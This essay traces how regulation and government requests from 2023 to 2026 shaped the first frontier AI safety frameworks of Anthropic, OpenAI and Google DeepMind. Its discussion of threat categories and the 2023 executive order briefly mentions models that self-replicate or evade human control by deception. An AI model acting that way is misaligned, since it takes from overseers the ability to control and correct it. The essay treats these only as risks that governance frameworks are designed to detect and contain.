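# How actual and expected regulation shaped the first frontier AI safety frameworks

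## Early safety frameworks and the rules in prospect, 2023 to early 2025

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first framework on 19 September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such frameworks.

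No law required a framework when the first ones appeared, but the companies knew that governments in Washington, Brussels, London and Sacramento were working on rules for the same models in the same months. Any assessment of how far those rules, some of which never took effect, shaped what the companies wrote has to start from what a framework contains and the order of events.

### What a framework contains

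"Catastrophic" refers to very large-scale harm. Anthropic (2023) meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) uses the same dollar figure.

The three early developers listed mostly the same threats: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that could act or copy themselves without human direction. OpenAI also tracked persuasion. Google DeepMind made machine-learning research a separate category. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) explained that a model good at such research might set off an escalation in AI capabilities that nobody could manage.

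For each threat, the developer then picks one or more capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI graded every threat from "low" to "critical". A model could reach "high" on weapons by enabling someone with, say, an introductory biology course to create a known threat. Anthropic loosely based its scheme on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. A model reached AI Safety Level 3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself.

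An if-then commitment ties a threshold to a safeguard: it is a promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, gives a short example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it. His longer version also covers theft, because anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. The developer must therefore keep the weights out of terrorists' hands as well. A developer that can do neither should not deploy the model or even store it. Part of the appeal is that people can sign whether they expect such a model next year or never, since the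 promise requires little beyond testing until a model reaches the stated capability.

Testing is difficult because evaluations take time and a model may grow more capable between tests. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training effort, adjusted for better methods) and every three months. It aimed to design its tests to give warning before a model became dangerous, with a sixfold safety margin in effective compute. Because that margin is wider than the fourfold testing interval, a model that shows no warning signs at one test should still be below the dangerous level at the next. OpenAI set its interval at a twofold increase. Google DeepMind promised only to test often enough to have notice before a model crossed a threshold.

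Safeguards include deployment measures, which limit what users can get from a model, and security measures, which protect the weights. OpenAI said it would release only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. Anthropic committed to pause training if its safeguards were not ready. Google DeepMind's first version was looser because, as Karnofsky pointed out, it let the company decide case by case which safeguards went with which threshold.

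The last element is governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer reported every quarter to the board, which had to approve any change to the policy. At OpenAI, an advisory group made recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI also promised outside audits, but neither company gave an outsider the power to enforce anything, and either could rewrite its own document. Anthropic has since dropped the commitment that drew the most attention, its commitment to pause. Williams and Freund describe this February 2026 change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

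### Picking out the riskiest models

Most AI models lack the capabilities these documents address, and nobody wanted to run costly weapons-related tests on all of them. Lawmakers and developers therefore both needed a cheap way to tell which models deserved attention.

The usual answer was training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to make a model. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step on floating-point numbers, the approximate form of real numbers that computers use for most of the numbers in training. Training compute is easy to confuse with a machine's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. A data center that performs 10²⁰ operations a second would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶.

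That last number was the reporting threshold in the US executive order of October 2023, and the order's text (Federal Register, 2023) shows why a number was attractive. The order defined the models of concern, "dual-use foundation models", largely by what they could do, such as lowering the barrier for non-experts who want to make weapons. But a model's capabilities can be identified only after it has been built and tested, and the tests were immature. A developer can calculate the compute before training starts. The order therefore set a compute threshold, to apply until the Secretary of Commerce settled on better conditions. Developers also used compute, but to decide when to test their models again.

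Compute is a rough proxy for danger. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which implies that models trained with the same amount of compute can pose different risks.

### The rules and the frameworks side by side

| Date | Rules, proposals and government requests | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies accept the White House commitments | |
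| 12 September 2023 | Eight more companies accept them | |
| 19 September 2023 | | Anthropic publishes its RSP |
| 27 October 2023 | UK publishes "emerging processes" for AI safety | Six companies publish safety policies at UK request |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit; US announces its AI Safety Institute | |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
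| February 2024 | California senator introduces SB 1047 | |
| 17 May 2024 | | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies accept the Seoul commitments | |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | |
| October 2024 | | Anthropic publishes version 2 of its RSP |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110 | |
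| February 2025 | Paris summit, the Seoul deadline | Google DeepMind updates; Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish their first |

Governments announced most of these rules well before they wrote them. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) came with a notice that the administration was preparing an executive order and that the President would seek legislation. In September the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as "an important bridge to government action". Anthropic published its RSP a week later, when its staff could be fairly sure that rules were coming but could only guess what would be in them.

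The expected rules were also fragile. By the time of the Paris summit, the executive order had been revoked and SB 1047 had been vetoed. The EU AI Act was law, but its duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. For nearly the whole period, then, the companies were responding to their own promises, to requests, and to laws that might not take effect.

### Four ways a rule can shape a framework

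A developer can anticipate a rule before it is written. Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of work by ARC Evals (METR's name at the time) and of "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, the EU and the US. A company may anticipate a law because it wants to be ready for it or because it hopes to make it look unnecessary, and the resulting document could be the same in both cases.

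A rule can also set a deadline. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. A deadline mainly affects when a company publishes, and perhaps whether it does, but it may not change the framework's content. For example, on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) published an update on its voluntary commitments that gave the same limits on deploying and developing risky models as it had published in December 2023.

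Rules can also shape a framework's content by supplying a requirement or a phrase. Anthropic, for example, acknowledged that the deployment measures for its then-current models matched much of what it had promised the White House in July.

The last route is adoption, in which lawmakers write an existing practice into law, so the influence seems to run from the frameworks to regulation. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, obliges large developers to publish a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk, and OpenAI later wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of that law and of the EU's code of practice. Williams and Freund describe the early voluntary frameworks as a foundation for these rules. Their adoption cannot have influenced developers in 2023, but the expectation of it could have. A developer that thinks legislators will copy existing practice has a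 reason to publish early, and to publish a framework it could accept as law. Karnofsky openly presented voluntary commitments as prototypes for regulation, to try out before anyone made them compulsory.

### What counts as evidence

The order of dates can rule out an explanation more easily than it can establish one. Anthropic published its RSP six weeks before President Biden signed the executive order, so the order's text cannot have supplied the RSP's content, although Anthropic may well have anticipated it. Publication dates can also mislead, because the relevant date is when a company settled a point, and outsiders can seldom see that. OpenAI published its framework seven weeks after the order but had chosen its main threat categories before the signing. Its update for the UK summit had already described the planned framework and listed cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical and biological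 threats, and autonomy, and the UK government announced the companies' policies three days before the order was signed.

Shared wording is sometimes stronger evidence. The White House text of 2023 and the Seoul text of 2024 both contain the words "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights", which is too specific a phrase to appear in both by accident.

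However, two documents can resemble each other because both draw on a third. The British government used the term "responsible capability scaling" in October 2023, and in May 2024 Dragan and colleagues wrote that Google DeepMind's framework followed that approach. But the government had at least partly given a name to something developers and their advisers were already doing. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* describes the practice as one that several companies were already putting into action, and Anthropic had published its RSP, with thanks to ARC Evals, in September 2023. The circle of people involved was also small. In his acknowledgements, Karnofsky thanks people at METR, the UK AI Safety Institute, the funder Open Philanthropy, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic for more than a year of discussions.

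So we can learn very little from a shared worry about bioweapons, since everyone in that circle had it. We could learn more from an arbitrary detail, such as an unusual number or peculiar definition that appears in a rule, then in a later framework, and nowhere in the earlier work of METR or the companies.

The companies' own statements are the most direct evidence of why they wrote their frameworks. OpenAI wrote that its Preparedness Framework was one more way of meeting the voluntary commitments it had made in July 2023, and there is no reason to doubt that it saw a connection. But a company that has made promises to a government has every incentive to present its next project as fulfilling them, so the statement does not show whether OpenAI would have written the same document without those commitments.

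That requires comparing companies under a given pressure with companies free of it, or at least companies that reacted differently to the same pressure. Clean comparisons are scarce because the leading American developers signed nearly every commitment, but the White House commitments allow a partial one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted them on the same day. More than a year later, in September 2024, Karnofsky counted Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the three industry leaders with relatively detailed frameworks. The commitments may have contributed to those three frameworks, but they were not enough to produce one at the other four companies. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, as the Seoul deadline arrived.

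## The White House commitments of July 2023 and the first frameworks

Anthropic published its RSP in September 2023, sixty days after signing the White House commitments, which were then the closest thing the United States had to a rule for frontier models. If the wording of any government document shaped the first frameworks, rather than just the expectation of rules, it was most likely that of these commitments.

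### What the companies promised

In May 2023, the White House called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. By 21 July, seven companies had agreed to eight commitments, which the White House set out in full in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

The companies promised to red-team every major new model before public release, which meant having testers deliberately attack the model to find out what harm it could do. Some of the testers had to come from outside the company. They were to focus particularly on biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the model's use of tools and physical systems, self-replication, and societal harms such as bias.

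The industry had probably supplied much of the White House's list of risks. According to OpenAI, outsiders tested GPT-4 for weapons and cyber risks, tool use and self-replication before its release, which came well before the commitments. OpenAI's description lists these risks in the same order as the White House text, though OpenAI wrote it in October 2023 and may have arranged it to match.

The companies agreed to set up or join a forum where they would develop common safety standards and tell one another about new capabilities, emerging threats and attempts to get around safeguards. They made a vaguer commitment to engage closely with governments "as appropriate".

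The promise on model weights was more concrete. Each company agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff whose jobs required it, run a program to detect insider threats, and store the weights in a suitably secure environment. The other commitments covered rewards for outsiders who report flaws, marks on AI-generated audio and images, public reports on new models, research on societal risks, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

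The commitments constrained the companies less than they might seem to. Those that concerned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan. A company could therefore release a model that only equaled GPT-4 without having committed to red-team it. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought the commitments' explicit focus on the frontier notable. The commitments also didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account, according to *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report carried by PBS.

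### How long the promises were to last

The companies wrote that they intended to keep to the list "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", which is weaker than promising to do so. The clause has no end date, so the commitments would continue if regulation never came. It also doesn't specify who decides when a regulation covers substantially the same issues, or whose regulations count, so a company could reasonably ask whether a European or Californian law would release it.

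Still, the clause shows how the parties understood the commitments. The White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". In OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, published the same day, the company's vice president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, noted that policymakers were considering new laws and said the commitments contributed "specific and concrete practices" to that discussion. Anyone drafting a company policy in August 2023 therefore had good reason to expect that a later law would include at least the July commitments.

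In *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (November 2023), Anthropic similarly hoped that its RSP would serve as a prototype for regulation, "though crucially, not as an alternative to regulation".

### The eight commitments beside the two frameworks

Anthropic placed its models at the time, including Claude 2, at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), one level below ASL-3. The table compares the July commitments with Anthropic's policy and the framework OpenAI published in December.

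| White House commitment | Anthropic's RSP 1.0 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (beta) |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team new models | Regular evaluations; at ASL-3, expert red-teaming that the model must pass | Evaluations graded "low" to "critical"; testing access for outside researchers and governments |
| Share information | Disclosure to other labs, from ASL-3 | Little beyond the testing access |
| Protect unreleased weights | The same three measures, almost word for word, and more | Tighter security once risk reaches "high" |
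| Reward reports of flaws | Reporting channels; bug bounties among the security measures | None |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | None | None |
| Report publicly on new models | Model cards; evaluation results where possible | Refers to existing system cards |
| Research societal risks | Left to the company's other work | Left to the company's other work |
| Apply AI to major social problems | None | None |

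Anthropic credited British, European and American policy proposals alongside ARC Evals' work, but did not name the proposals. In September 2023 the EU was still negotiating its AI Act and Britain was five weeks from publishing its guidance, so the July commitments are the most likely government text for Anthropic's staff to have worked from.

Anthropic clearly did work from the July commitments in one part of its policy. Every passage that cites them concerns ASL-2, the safeguards for models it already had. The deployment measures at that level largely match the July list: model cards, an acceptable-use policy, channels for reporting problems, training models to refuse harmful requests, and automated detection of misuse. Anthropic was already doing most of this, and it said that the policy changed nothing about its present products beyond existing safety practices.

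The security of model weights is a better test of the commitments' influence, because Anthropic explained why it was protecting them. It wrote that it did not believe merely possessing current models posed a significant risk, but that it would protect the weights "in keeping with our commitments earlier this year". It then listed the three White House measures in nearly the same words, and applied them to models at the level of Claude 2, which the scope clause of July had left out. This is about as direct a statement of influence as these documents contain, since Anthropic attributed the precaution to its promise rather than to catastrophic risk. It might well have done much of this regardless, however, because any company would want to keep competitors away from its weights. Anthropic called its full set of ASL-2 security measures a "superset" of the commitments, and drew it from a forthcoming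 report by researchers at the RAND Corporation and the security firm Pattern Labs.

At ASL-3, Anthropic's framework went further than the July commitment to carry out red-teaming. Anthropic wrote that higher levels might require showing that testers had failed to elicit catastrophic risks, "as opposed to merely a commitment to perform red-teaming". World-class experts would spend at least dozens of hours on each topic, and Anthropic would not deploy the model if they could get seriously dangerous help from it.

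None of the eight commitments makes a release depend on a test result. The White House's preamble mentions a duty to make products safe before introducing them. But a company could have red-teamed a model, found that it helped novices with pathogens, published the finding and released the model without violating the text of any commitment.

The parts of the RSP that attracted attention all follow from that link, which the July text lacks. It has no safety levels, so it gives companies no way to classify one model as needing stronger protection than another. It sets no fixed intervals for evaluation during training, because its red-teaming commitment applies to public releases. It also has no equivalent of the RSP's pause. Under the RSP, if a test showed warning signs and the security measures for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and work out whether the test had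 been too cautious. If the danger was real, training would not resume until Anthropic had defined the next level and put that level's containment measures in place. If the model had already reached the next level, the company would lock down the weights immediately and senior staff would consider deleting them. Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford to pause.

The July commitments therefore help explain what Anthropic promised at the lower levels of the RSP, for models it considered safe enough to sell, but they explain very little of what it promised for more dangerous models.

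### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI called its Preparedness Framework another way of meeting the July commitments, but the text follows them less closely than Anthropic's framework does. It does not repeat the three measures for protecting weights. OpenAI's October update had used the White House's heading on weights almost word for word. In December, OpenAI replaced that general promise with a conditional one, to harden its security by the time the risk in any category, measured before safeguards, reached "high". The continued access for governments and outside researchers does fit the July promise of external red-teaming.

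The rest has no source in the White House text. This includes the four grades of risk, the separate scores before and after safeguards, the limits on deployment and development, and the safety drills. The July list of testing priorities also omits persuasion. OpenAI acknowledged other organizations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and encouraged the industry to adopt similar approaches, which suggests it saw those policies as the closest to its own framework.

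In October OpenAI described a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, which had to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability threshold and had already reviewed GPT-4. OpenAI said it was using lessons from that review to design its new framework. At least one company had therefore tied release decisions to a capability threshold before the White House asked it for commitments.

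### The British request and a comparison with British guidance

The UK government provided a second prompt in September 2023, when its Technology Secretary asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists nine areas for the policies to cover, beginning with responsible capability scaling. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names the seven recipients, which were the same companies that had signed the White House commitments, except with DeepMind in place of Google. OpenAI replied with the October update that outlined its framework.

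*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared Anthropic's RSP with what British officials wanted. It used the guidance that the British government issued with the replies. The guidance on capability scaling contained 27 practices. Four researchers each picked six that they thought any such policy needed to reduce catastrophic risk significantly. They kept the practices that at least two of them had chosen, merged two on thresholds, and judged the RSP against the resulting seven, qualitatively and without scores.

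The researchers praised Anthropic for combining forecasts with tests of current capabilities, preparing for a pause, and requiring safeguards to achieve a stated result.

The researchers' main complaint was that the thresholds were too vague for two experts to agree on whether a model had crossed one. Their example was Anthropic's tentative ASL-4 threshold for misuse, which a model would reach if it made AI the primary source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. They took this to mean that the risk from AI would equal the risk from everything else. One published estimate puts the existing risk of a bioweapons disaster with more than a thousand deaths above 1 percent a year. The most tolerant limit they found in other industries for accidents on that scale was 0.01 percent a year, a hundred times lower. Because the threshold is relative, a model could also reach ASL-4 without becoming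 any more dangerous if better defenses cut the ordinary risk of bioweapons. The complaint about vagueness is hard to dispute, but the case for the proposed remedy, numerical limits on the probability of catastrophe, is weaker. Nobody can yet measure such probabilities for an AI model, and the researchers themselves called their figures very tentative.

The other shortfalls concerned external auditors and governments. Anthropic planned external audits only from ASL-4, and the researchers wanted them from ASL-3. The only passage they found on informing governments was about consulting authorities before loosening the policy in an extreme emergency. They missed a line in which Anthropic said it would work with law enforcement or national security authorities on the most serious cases of misuse, but neither passage commits Anthropic to telling a government that a model has crossed a threshold.

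The comparison cannot show that British guidance shaped the RSP, which was five weeks older, but it does show what officials wanted that Anthropic had not volunteered. In July, Anthropic had promised the White House that it would work toward sharing information on dangerous capabilities with governments. Its policy two months later included very little of that promise, but almost all of its promise to protect model weights. Protecting the weights also protected Anthropic's most valuable property, while reporting to a government would have involved that government in its decisions.

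### The Accord of September 2026

The White House returned to voluntary commitments three years later. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, as *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection signed the 2023 commitments but not the accord.

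The 2023 commitments were mostly about what a company should test, protect and disclose, whereas the Accord is about who checks the company. Its four layers are controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The 2023 commitments provided for independent experts in red-teaming but did not mention auditors or company boards. The first frameworks already included some of these checks, such as Anthropic's quarterly reports to its board and OpenAI's third-party audits, but boards and auditors are so common in companies that the overlap doesn't prove the White House took the idea from the frameworks.

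Like the 2023 commitments, the Accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies in 2023 expected regulation to replace their promises, but according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the White House is considering whether to make the Accord itself binding.

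## The 2023 US executive order's reporting duties

In July 2023, as part of their commitments to the White House, the companies promised to work toward sharing information on dangerous capabilities with governments. The White House made this part compulsory through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring such information. Of the American measures aimed at catastrophic AI risk before the Paris summit, only this one had legal force.

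### Which models the order covered

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines a dual-use foundation model by five features. The model is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and is useful in a wide range of contexts. It also performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or could easily be modified to do so.

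The order gives three examples of such a risk:

- The model makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.
- It enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets.
- It can evade human control or oversight by deception or obfuscation.

The order counted a model as dual-use even if it had safeguards meant to keep users from accessing its dangerous capabilities. In practice, the interim compute thresholds (10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences) determined which models were subject to reporting.

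### What companies had to disclose

The duty applied to companies that were developing a potential dual-use foundation model or had shown that they intended to. They had to keep the government informed about their current and planned training work and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights and the physical and digital security protecting them. Finally, they had to share their red-teaming results and describe what they had done to meet safety objectives, such as adding safeguards.

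The order told NIST, the US standards agency, to write guidance on red-teaming. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report any tests they had run on four topics: help for non-state actors seeking biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

The order separately required any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The interim threshold applied to clusters housed in a single data center, with very fast connections between machines and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. Commerce could therefore learn who was able to train a very large model even if nobody had announced one.

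### The survey, the proposed rule and the revocation

The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The order did not name a provision, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* identified section 705 as the likely basis. That section lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and Commerce later relied on it explicitly. The work fell to Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which regularly surveys industries that matter to defense. According to the institute, BIS had last assessed the AI sector in 1994.

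On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said companies would have 30 days to respond and that "any company that doesn't want to comply is a red flag for me", Shepardson (2024) reported for Reuters. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies will need to start reporting their safety tests* that the companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard.

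In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed replacing this one-off survey with regular reporting. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the survey a pilot. Under the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), a company would email BIS every quarter if it had carried out a training run above 10²⁶ operations, had acquired a sufficiently large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete response and seven to clarify an unclear one. After reporting any such activity, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this each quarter, until it had done so for seven quarters in a row.

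The questions would cover the three subjects in the order, plus any other information about a model's safety and reliability or about national security concerns. Commerce could presumably have used that last category to ask about a company's safety framework, although the proposal did not mention frameworks. The proposal also changed the definition of a cluster, so that the machines would no longer have to be in one data center but the connections between them would have to be three times as fast.

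BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. That range is wide given that BIS had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, though it may have been trying to keep the companies' answers confidential. It estimated that responding would take a total of 5,000 hours a year, which for 15 companies is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

Commerce appears never to have finalized the rule. Public comments closed on 11 October 2024. The rule was still a proposal in a copy collected that November for AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order on which the proposal was based. His 2026 order on frontier models made government review voluntary, according to California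 Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*.

The public knows very little about what companies reported in the meantime. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), issued on the order's first anniversary, said that developers had notified Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters. It did not name a company or describe a result. The Defense Production Act makes such responses confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defense. It is also unclear which models the results concerned, since BIS observed that the compute threshold was higher than the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use".

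### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Republicans objected to the use of the Act before BIS had sent its first survey. In December 2023 Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers said the order "moves us into a permission based approval process". Saif Khan, an adviser at Commerce, answered that it was "really just an information gathering exercise", according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). By late January 2024 the tech lobby and conservative activists had joined them, according to a Politico report reproduced in AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024).

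Khan was right about the text, since nothing in section 4.2 let Commerce approve or refuse a model. But the critics also argued that the Act did not allow the government to demand this information at all.

Mehra (2025) made that argument at length in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center. She conceded that section 705 is broadly worded, but it grants the power to collect information to administer the Act, and in her view the Act exists to secure supplies for national defense. Presidents have used the Act for military contracts during the Korean War, the Trans-Alaska pipeline and ventilators during the pandemic. AI was not in short supply, and the required reports seemed to her better suited to preparing future regulation. She thought a court might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find that Congress has delegated a power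 of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly said so.

Mehra argued that the reporting duty served vague social goals, but the passages she quoted, on labeling AI-generated content and on harms such as discrimination and disinformation, come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle. The tests listed in section 4.2 concerned biological weapons, software exploits, tool use and self-replication, most of which are much easier to connect to national defense. She also suggested that compliance could be economically significant, but BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours suggests otherwise. Her point about supply is harder to answer.

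Commerce answered in the Federal Register that it needed the information to understand supply. It said military contractors would build these models into aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software, so the government had to find out who was making them, whether they were reliable and secure enough for defense work, and whether it needed to encourage production. It also had to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons. This last reason is closest to the concerns in the companies' safety frameworks, and Commerce had to present it as a question about defense industry investment to fit it under the Act.

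The Institute for Law & AI called the main public objections "legally dubious", including the claim that the Act is about production and not restriction. But it found the order's use of section 705 unusual and potentially troubling. Past surveys had recorded an industry's state at one moment, whereas the order's reporting duty had no end date. President George H. W. Bush had also complained in 1992 that using the section to collect industrial data in peacetime would intrude on American businesses. On this reasoning, the January survey was fairly safe from legal challenge, and the quarterly reports would have been more vulnerable.

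As of July 2024, the institute knew of no lawsuit, and the revocation left the question unsettled. The Act contains much stronger powers than the one Biden used. Title I lets a president force companies to put government contracts first. In 2026, Lawfare, a legal publication, judged that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was probably threatening to use that power in a dispute over AI safety guardrails.

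### Did the frameworks borrow from the order?

Anthropic's RSP came before the order, so only OpenAI's framework of December 2023 and Google DeepMind's of May 2024 could have borrowed from the order's text. The table shows which risks each document listed separately.

| Risk | July 2023 commitments | Order's definition | Order's interim tests | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
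| Weapons | Biological, chemical, radiological | CBRN | Biological | CBRN | Biological |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool use | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Self-replication or autonomy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Societal harms such as bias | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Evading control by deception | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Persuasion | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Machine-learning research | No | No | No | No | Yes |

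The order's interim tests cover the first four topics of the July commitments in the same sequence, with weapons narrowed to biological weapons. The tests almost certainly derive from those commitments. OpenAI and Google had both signed them, so the commitments are a likelier source than the order for most of what the two companies' frameworks have in common with the order.

OpenAI's timeline supports the same conclusion, since it had chosen its threat categories before the order was signed. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced a team, led by Aleksander Madry, to track these threats and write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". The categories already included nuclear threats, which were in the order but not in the July commitments. When Madry described the work to senators, the framework was still in development, but the policy had become the Preparedness Framework and the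 category "autonomous replication and adaptation" had become "model autonomy". The new name is broader, but it does not come from the order.

If OpenAI or Google DeepMind had copied from the order, their frameworks should contain parts of it that were new in October 2023. The clearest new part is the example of a model that evades human control by deception, and neither company made that a separate category. Neither company adopted 10²⁶ operations as a trigger for testing, either. OpenAI's page introducing its framework linked to the July commitments but not to the order.

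In one closer parallel, the order classified models by what they could do regardless of their safeguards, and OpenAI's framework scored each model both before and after safeguards. Given the timing, OpenAI could have borrowed the idea from the order, but anyone worried about stolen weights would have reached the same idea, because a thief can remove the safeguards.

### Reporting as a reason to test

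The order did not require any company to write a safety framework or to halt in response to any test result. Until NIST issued its guidance, a company had to report only the tests it had chosen to run on the four topics. If it found that its model could help a novice make a pathogen, it had to tell Commerce, but section 4.2 did not bar it from releasing the model. Similarly, a company with poor security for its model weights could comply by describing that security accurately.

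Officials sometimes implied that the order required more than it did. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted to know that systems were safe before their release, and that "companies need to meet that bar". Section 4.2 set no safety standard for release. It did not even require companies to submit their results before a release, although Shepardson wrote that it did.

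The duty could still have led companies to test more systematically. A company that had already decided what to test, when, and who was responsible could answer a government questionnaire within 30 days fairly easily, while one that tested haphazardly would have had to reconstruct what it had done or admit to the Commerce Department that it had done little. The proposed six-month forecast would also have required companies to plan how much compute their training runs would use, a measure Anthropic and OpenAI were already using to schedule their evaluations.

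Requiring companies to disclose whatever their tests found also gave them an incentive to avoid awkward disclosures by not running the tests. Confidentiality made a bad result less damaging. A common NIST standard might have made gaps in testing more obvious, but companies answered the January survey without one.

The survey itself probably did little to shape the early frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs before BIS sent it, and only OpenAI could have been anticipating it. Google DeepMind published its framework almost four months after the survey, but Dragan and colleagues linked that framework to the British idea of responsible capability scaling.

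Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which waited for the Seoul deadline, offer a rough comparison. Commerce never named the companies it surveyed, but all three were likely candidates because of their computing resources. None of them published a safety framework while the order was in force. Any evidence that the reporting duty changed how they tested their models would be in their internal records and their confidential answers to Commerce.

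## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and its code of practice

The American reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months. In the autumn of 2023, while the White House was finishing the executive order that created it, the European Union was negotiating rules for many of the same models. Those rules became law as part of the EU AI Act. A developer that signs the code of practice drawn up under the Act promises to have a safety framework and to give a regulator an unredacted copy. In under two years, a kind of document that companies had begun writing voluntarily had become a standard way to comply with European law.

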